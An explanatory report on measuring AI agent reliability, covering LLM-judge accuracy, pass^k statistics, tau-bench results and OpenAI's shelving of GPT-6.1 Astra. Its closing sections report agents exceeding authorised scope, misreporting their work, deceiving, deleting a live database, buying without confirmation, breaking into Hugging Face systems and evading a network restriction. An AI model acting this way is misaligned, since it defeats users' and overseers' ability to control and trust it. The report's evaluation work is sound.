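The most useful measurement for agents comes from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 pairs, each with an output and a criterion. The output is a research report in 1,615 pairs, averaging about 7,100 tokens, and the full record of a coding agent's work in the other 843, averaging about 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labelled every pair independently. They agreed on 90.4% of the pairs and settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

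Eighteen models then judged the same pairs. Peng and colleagues report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of satisfied criteria that a judge passes and the share of unsatisfied criteria that it fails. In terms of the two error rates, it is

$$1 - \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best judge of research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was the best judge of coding, at 89.4%. GPT-5.4's two error rates on coding therefore add up to about 21 points. If they were equal, it would give a perfect agent a score of 89.4%. The actual score would probably be lower, because Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was strict on coding and often treated optional steps as required.

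The human annotators averaged 94.49% against the final labels on research reports, just below the best judge, and 90.50% on coding, about a point above the best judge. The best judges are therefore about as accurate as a single careful person, and some of the remaining error comes from the difficulty of the task. RuVerBench probably understates that difficulty, because Peng and colleagues removed the roughly 6% of criteria that were too vague to label or impossible to settle from the evidence.

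Judges often accepted partial evidence as full success or added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one example, a hidden system prompt forbids the assistant to reveal secret keys or to mention this rule. When the user asks for a key, the assistant refuses but mentions the rule. The judge still passes the response on a criterion about not revealing the system prompt, because the assistant kept the key secret.

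Every model that Peng and colleagues tried as a judge was less accurate when given four or five coding criteria at once, often by more than ten points. Taking the majority of three to five votes from one judge helped somewhat, but further votes added little because they can't remove mistakes that the judge makes every time.

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, tested judges on ordinary instruction following, including conversations and system prompts. People labelled 6,011 responses to 842 prompts, which average 5.38 instructions each. The study reports separate F1 scores for instructions that a response obeyed and instructions that it broke:

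| Judge | F1, obeyed instructions | F1, broken instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.848 | 0.282 |

The first column is nearly useless. The responses obeyed 74.6% of the instructions, so a judge that marked every instruction as followed would score about 0.85 there, roughly the same as Qwen3-8B, and zero in the second column. If Gemini 3 Pro's precision and recall on broken instructions are about equal, it misses around a third of them, and around a third of the instructions it marks as broken were in fact followed.

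Judges did better on instructions about numbers and format than on those about style or suitability for a social situation, which most need a judge. They also ranked responses less accurately when stronger models had written them. Error rates measured on last year's outputs may therefore understate the errors on this year's, when scores are closest to the judge's limit.

Which judge looks best also depends on what researchers compare the judges with. *AgentJudgeBench*, a test with 3,808 tool-using tasks, compared judges with a program and with people. When the judges could see the correct answer, QwQ-32B agreed most with the program, but GPT-OSS-120B agreed most with people.

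### Choosing between programs and judges

Program checks are better for anything they can cover. They make mistakes too, as the faulty prompts in IFEval show, but a program makes the same mistake every time, so someone can find and fix it. A program that counts words correctly can support a claim of 99.9% reliability on word limits, given enough test prompts. No judge in these studies is accurate enough to support that claim by itself.

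Program checks leave out much of what users care about. Pyatkin and colleagues' flower-shop example passed every program check without answering the question, and even a mediocre judge might have caught the failure. A judge with an error of several points is still good enough to find that kind of failure, or to tell a model that follows 60% of its instructions from one that follows 80%. AGENTIF's mixed method is sensible because the judge does only the part that needs understanding and a program does the counting.

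For rare failures, a second judge can help. MagicSchool uses panels of judges on its most critical checks and stops at the first judge that passes an output, so an alarm is raised only when every judge fails it. If two judges each err independently 3% of the time, the false-alarm rate falls from 3% to 0.09%, while the share of real failures missed rises from 3% to about 6%. A true pass rate of 98% would then be measured as 98.0%. Real judges aren't fully independent, but Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding, so a panel of different models should remove many false alarms.

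Human review of the reported failures works even better. In 10,000 outputs with a true success rate of 98%, a single judge with a 3% error rate would report 488 failures. By reading only those, fewer than one output in 20, careful reviewers would clear 294 and confirm 194, which puts the success rate at 98.06%.

This kind of review can't find the failures that the judge passed. If the judge missed a third of real failures, as Gemini 3 Pro may do, reviewers would confirm about 133 and put the rate at 98.7%. About one in 140 passed outputs would contain a failure, so a small random sample of them would find few or none. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* recommends keeping a set of severe cases that the judge should always fail. Running the judge on this set measures how many severe failures it misses, though it may still miss subtler ones.

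## What a deployed system needs, from τ-bench to GPT-6.1 Astra

A deployed agent has to follow its instructions for every customer, including two customers who want exactly the same thing. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this in simulated customer service. The team worked at Sierra, which builds such agents. In each task, a language model plays the agent and GPT-4 plays a customer. The agent has a written policy and tools that read or change a database of orders or flight bookings. The customer has a private brief with an identity, a goal and preferences.

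τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. If she has to choose, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else in the database, and tell her the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. A program compares the final database with the correct one and searches the agent's messages for the two figures, so the test needs no judge model.

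This check misses some policy violations. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent still passes if it makes the right return but breaks the policy by not asking the customer to confirm it.

A pass doesn't prove that the agent used the policy. In the τ-bench paper, removing the policy from GPT-4o's prompt lowered its success rate on retail tasks only from 61.2% to 56.8%. On airline tasks, where the rules are less intuitive, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Most of the retail passes therefore came from common sense, and 56.8% is roughly GPT-4o's baseline on those tasks.

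### All of k runs, or at least one

Researchers who test code generation often use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds. It suits problems where a program can test every try and keep one that works. A company can't hold several conversations with a customer and keep the best one, so Yao and colleagues proposed *pass^k*, the chance that all $k$ tries succeed.

Suppose a tester runs a task $n$ times and $c$ of the runs succeed. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ of the runs, and $\binom{c}{k}$ of those choices contain only successes. Averaging over tasks gives the two estimates:

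$$\text{pass\^{}}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right], \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

If six of eight runs succeed, both runs succeed in 15 of the 28 pairs of runs, and both fail in one. The estimate of pass^2 is therefore 15/28, or 0.54, and the estimate of pass@2 is 27/28, or 0.96. Squaring 6/8 would give 0.56 for pass^2, but this method overestimates on average because chance variation in a rate raises its expected square. For $k = 1$, both measures equal the ordinary success rate.

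Reliable@k uses variants of a prompt, while pass^k repeats the same task. The conversations in τ-bench still vary because the simulated customer words its messages differently in each run.

GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, averaged more than 60% on a single run of the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was below 25%. If its chance of success had been 61.2% on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o must have succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and rarely on others, much as failures in IFEval++ were concentrated in the same cases.

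Errors in the original test caused some of the failures. Princeton's *Benchmark* page keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 had problems such as dates in the past or answer keys that contradicted the policy. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement describes later corrections to the retail and airline tasks.

### Repeated runs in 2026

Frontier models now routinely pass more than 80% of tasks in the older τ-bench domains on a single run, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* post. A newer domain, τ-Banking, is much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes 97 tasks in which an agent must find a bank's rules in 698 documents. The average task requires 18.6 of those documents and 9.5 tool calls, and some of the tools appear only in the documents.

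| Model and set-up | One run, pass^1 (%) | All four runs, pass^4 (%) | pass^4 if all tasks were equally hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, searching files from a command line | 25.5 | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.2, searching by similarity of meaning | 24.7 | 13.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.5, free to choose its search method | 37.4 | 20.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, given the right documents | 39.7 | 26.8 | 2.5 |

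GPT-5.5 passed all four runs on 20 of the 97 tasks. If Sierra ran each task exactly four times, those 20 tasks account for 80 of the model's roughly 145 successes. The other 65 or so came from tasks that the model passed in some runs and failed in others.

GPT-5.2 had a slightly higher average single-run score when it searched from a command line, but it passed all four runs on only nine tasks, compared with 13 when it searched by meaning. A difference of four tasks is too small to show that one method is more consistent, but it does show that the set-up with the best average need not have the best pass^4. Some of the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 may also be due to GPT-5.5's wider choice of search methods.

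About 4% of the failures happened because the agent believed the customer too readily. In one task, the agent files a dispute over a transaction, and the system shows the dispute as under review. The customer then claims that the bank has approved every dispute and asks for the money. Many agents paid without checking. A bank would care more about that mistake than about most of the others that lower the average.

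### Reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability separately from average success rate. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 sound airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks. Their twelve measures cover consistency between runs, robustness to small changes, how well a model predicts its own failures, and safety.

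One of the measures, outcome consistency, is the average of $1 - 4\hat{p}_t(1-\hat{p}_t)$ over all tasks, where $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task $t$. A task the agent always passes or always fails contributes 1, and a task it passes half the time contributes 0. An agent that failed everything would therefore have perfect consistency, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. In Princeton's airline table, an agent with 32.1% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.69, while another with 78.5% accuracy has only 0.50.

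Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page reports an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.829. Both figures fit 62 passes in 78 runs, three on each of 26 tasks, with mixed results on five tasks. The paper describes five runs per task, but no number of passes in 130 runs gives 79.5%. With three runs per task, GPT-5.5 would have passed every run on 18 or 19 tasks, or about 70%.

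The same page reports a compliance score, based on a judge model's check for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts of money, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to get around the policy. GPT-5.5 scored 0.936, which is consistent with a violation in five of the 78 runs. The 95% Wilson interval for the violation rate is 2.8% to 14.1%. The violations averaged 0.6 on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a serious one as 1, so at least one must have been serious if the judge was right.

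GPT-5.5 still has an overall reliability score of 0.89, the second highest of the 15 agents. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of that score because an average can hide a rare disaster. This is sensible, but a buyer who looks only at the overall score learns nothing about the violations.

Their main finding is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration (how closely a model's stated confidence matches its success rate) improved clearly, and violations became rarer. The evidence comes from only two benchmarks, with one agent program for each, and reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. The finding is a good reason to measure consistency directly, but it doesn't establish how fast reliability is improving in general.

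### Failures at 10,000 requests a day

A success rate is easier to judge as a number of failures. For a company that handles 10,000 requests a day:

| Success rate | Failures a day | Example of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 7,300 | GPT-OSS-20B on ReasonIF after finetuning |
| 0.80 | 2,000 | Roughly a frontier model on the older τ-bench domains |
| 0.959 | 410 | GPT-5 on the original IFEval prompts |
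| 0.999 | 10 | An illustrative target |

Raising the rate from 0.959 to 0.999, a gain of four points, removes 400 of the 410 daily failures. GPT-5's rate is also subject to sampling error because it comes from 541 prompts. Its Wilson interval of 93.9% to 97.3% corresponds to between 270 and 610 failures a day.

These numbers hold only if live requests resemble the test, which is often the weakest assumption in the calculation. Suppose a model follows the instructions in 99.9% of ordinary requests but only 90% of requests of some awkward kind. If the awkward kind makes up 1% of the test, the model scores 99.8%, which suggests 20 failures a day. If it makes up 20% of live requests, the same model will fail about 208 times a day, even though there was no mistake in the test.

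Simulated customers are a likely source of such differences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs lack many features of real people, such as varied expertise, local expressions and ungrammatical or ambiguous messages. A company can reduce the problem by testing on a random sample of its own past requests, though it will have to repeat the test when customers' requests change.

### How many passes a claim needs

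A model that passes every test prompt may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is $f$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $f$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. A perfect run on IFEval's 541 prompts therefore leaves room for a failure rate of about 3/541, or 0.55%, which would be 55 failures a day in the example above. (The two-sided Wilson interval is a little wider and allows 0.71%.)

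The same rule gives the number of trials needed to support a claim:

| Claimed success rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 300 | about 470 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A tester should choose the number of trials in advance. Someone who sees a failure and keeps adding trials until the result looks acceptable will approve too many bad models.

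A model with a true success rate of exactly 99.9% will usually fail this test, because its chance of 3,000 passes in a row is about 5%. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests has about a 74% chance of passing. A company that needs to demonstrate 99.9% should therefore either aim for a considerably better model or plan a longer test that allows a few failures.

The benchmarks for agents are much too small to support claims of this kind. A perfect run on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.6%, and a perfect run on the 26 sound airline tasks with a rate of up to about 11%. Running each task many times doesn't solve the problem, because the repeats don't measure performance on other tasks.

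Writing 3,000 different tasks with correct answers is much harder than paying to run them. In 2024, a τ-bench retail conversation cost about $0.61 with GPT-4o as the agent, so 3,000 would have cost about $1,800. Yao and colleagues refined their tasks by hand over repeated trials, and close to half of the airline tasks still turned out to be faulty.

The simulated customer also makes mistakes, which Shi and colleagues found serious enough to prevent success in 4 of 194 conversations, or about 2%. If those mistakes usually caused failures, even a perfect agent would score around 98%. A test like this can compare agents whose scores are far apart, but it can't show that an agent succeeds 99.9% of the time unless people review the failures.

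### When a rate is good enough

Whether a given rate is acceptable depends mainly on what happens after a failure. Compare an agent that writes malformed JSON with one that issues a refund it had no permission to give:

| | Malformed JSON | Refund without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one failure | A short delay | The money, and possibly a breach of rules |
| Does anyone notice? | The parser rejects it immediately | Perhaps only at the next audit |
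| Can anyone undo it? | There is nothing to undo | Only by recovering the money |
| Can a retry fix it? | Usually | No, because the agent has already acted |

At a success rate of 0.80, the JSON agent fails 2,000 times a day. If, for example, each failure costs one cent for another attempt, the daily total is about $20. At 0.999, the refund agent fails only 10 times a day, but if each failure loses $200, the daily total is $2,000, about 100 times as much.

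Rabanser and colleagues mention two cases that are closer to the refund. An AI assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, bought something without getting the required confirmation from the user. An average success rate gives these failures the same weight as minor ones, such as a misplaced comma.

How reliable a system needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its work. A programmer who reads an assistant's code before running it can catch many mistakes, which is one reason coding assistants became popular while they were still fairly unreliable. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful with that kind of review but unacceptable if it works alone. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend stricter requirements as agents become more autonomous.

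A developer can also make failures less harmful without improving the model. In τ-bench, the software enforces some of the policy's rules. If an agent tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, it gets an error message and the order doesn't change. Other rules, such as the number of free bags, exist only in the written policy, so the agent can break them. Moving a rule from the policy into the software turns a harmful failure into one the agent can correct. This works best for rules about amounts, accounts and permissions, where failures often do the most harm.

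Even so, blocked attempts are worth counting, because an agent that often tries to exceed its permissions depends heavily on the controls having no gaps. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording both the prohibited actions an agent attempted and how many of them the controls stopped.

### When a retry turns 0.80 into 0.96

If a checker catches every failure and the agent can safely try again, a success rate of 0.80 can rise to

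$$0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.80 = 0.96$$

In the earlier example, one retry would reduce 2,000 daily failures to 400 if requests that had just failed still had an 80% chance of success. That is true only if all requests are about equally hard.

As with the second attempts in ReasonIF, one independent retry raises the success rate by the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the chance of success on request $i$. The average of $p_i$ is pass^1, and the average of $p_i^2$ is pass^2. Therefore

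$$\text{pass@}2 = 2 \times \text{pass\^{}}1 - \text{pass\^{}}2$$

Suppose a model passes 80% of requests on average. If all requests are equally hard, pass^2, the chance that two runs of the same request both succeed, is 0.64, and a retry raises the success rate to 0.96. If the model always passes 80% of requests and always fails the rest, pass^2 is 0.80 and a retry adds nothing. If half of the requests always succeed and the other half succeed 60% of the time, pass^2 is 0.68 and a retry raises the success rate to 0.92. A developer can therefore work out the value of a retry from two runs of each test prompt, without building the retry system first.

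Results for a coding agent show how large the difference can be. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes an agent that ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work on a computer's command line. It passed 62.2% of the runs. Sorting the tasks in the way that *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) proposes gives three groups:

| Result over five runs | Tasks |
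|---|---|
| Always solved | 39 |
| Sometimes solved | 31 |
| Never solved | 19 |

If every task had been equally hard, one retry would have raised the success rate from 62% to 86%. The actual figure must be between 69% and 73%, depending on how the successes were spread among the 31 tasks that the agent solved on some tries but not others. With five tries, the success rate would have been 99% if the tasks had been equally hard, but the agent solved only 79% of them at least once, and more retries would do little for the 19 tasks it never solved.

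The checker also has to be accurate. If it detects only half of the failures, a retry on equally hard requests raises the success rate from 0.80 to 0.88 instead of 0.96. Terminal-Bench has tests that check whether a task is complete, but there is usually no such test for a customer's question about a refund.

The timing of a check also matters. Yao and colleagues left out methods in which an agent reflects on a failed attempt and starts again, because an agent serving a real customer has only one chance. But a company can let an agent redraft an email any number of times, provided that the check comes before the agent sends it.

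### Is there an agreed threshold?

Nobody has established a general success rate that makes an AI agent reliable enough to deploy. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to live use, but they don't propose numbers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends keeping the measures separate, so that a strong result on one can't make up for a weak result on another, and setting the minimum results before the test runs. A company that has already seen the scores may be tempted to choose a standard that its agent meets.

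Older industries have numerical targets for their worst failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this target would take about three billion flight hours without such an error, so testing alone can't show it. A company that wants very low rates of catastrophic failure from an agent would have the same problem and need to rely partly on limits on what the agent can do.

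A single threshold for all agents wouldn't make much sense, since the refund agent needs a far higher success rate than the JSON agent. It would be more useful for developers to publish the standard they applied, the number of trials, and the number of serious mistakes of each kind.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026. On September 28, it announced that it had shelved the release because the model hadn't met its standards in internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Much of what is known comes from an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the Wall Street Journal.

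The two main problems in the tests were that the model sometimes went beyond the task the user had authorised without asking permission, and sometimes inaccurately reported what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, it also sometimes used outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reports its work to the user.

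GPT-6.1 Astra was also less likely to stop before finishing a difficult task, a fault that OpenAI calls "model laziness". Jain described a trade-off between getting a model to push through obstacles and keeping it within its permissions. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks would reward persistence but might not measure whether the model stayed within its permissions. Sierra saw a milder form of the same problem in τ-Banking, where many models carried out the expected actions and then took others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer needed a replacement card.

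The two faults are especially bad together. A user who gets an accurate report of an unauthorised action can try to undo it. An inaccurate report makes the failure harder to notice, so the people who would normally catch mistakes can't do so reliably. Holding the model back was therefore reasonable even if the failures were fairly rare, although the published information doesn't show how rare they were.

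Neither of those news reports gives a failure rate, the number of test runs or the score the model needed. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the same faults in more detail but has no figures either. Readers therefore cannot tell from these reports whether GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions once in 100 tasks or once in 100,000.

OpenAI published slightly more about the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at its release on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

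That is a relative gain, and it has the same weakness as the ReasonIF score that more than doubled. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been flagged on 1% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra would have been flagged on 50 in every 10,000. If GPT-5.6 Sol's rate had been 10%, GPT-6 Astra's would have been 500. A simulation of 54,000 tasks is large enough to measure quite rare failures. If it found none, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.006%. The number of flags, with an estimate of how many were correct, would be much more informative than the ratio.

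OpenAI's internal standard may also have changed during the year. In the summer, after its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, OpenAI strengthened its alignment training and thresholds before continuing some of its work on Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have faced a stricter test than earlier models. But Rai also reports that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, so a stricter test probably isn't the whole explanation.

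After shelving the release, OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the decline and to keep refining the underlying model, which could help shape later versions of GPT-6. None of the three news reports gives a new release date. OpenAI had separately paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got around a network restriction on September 20. According to Mint, that agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra.
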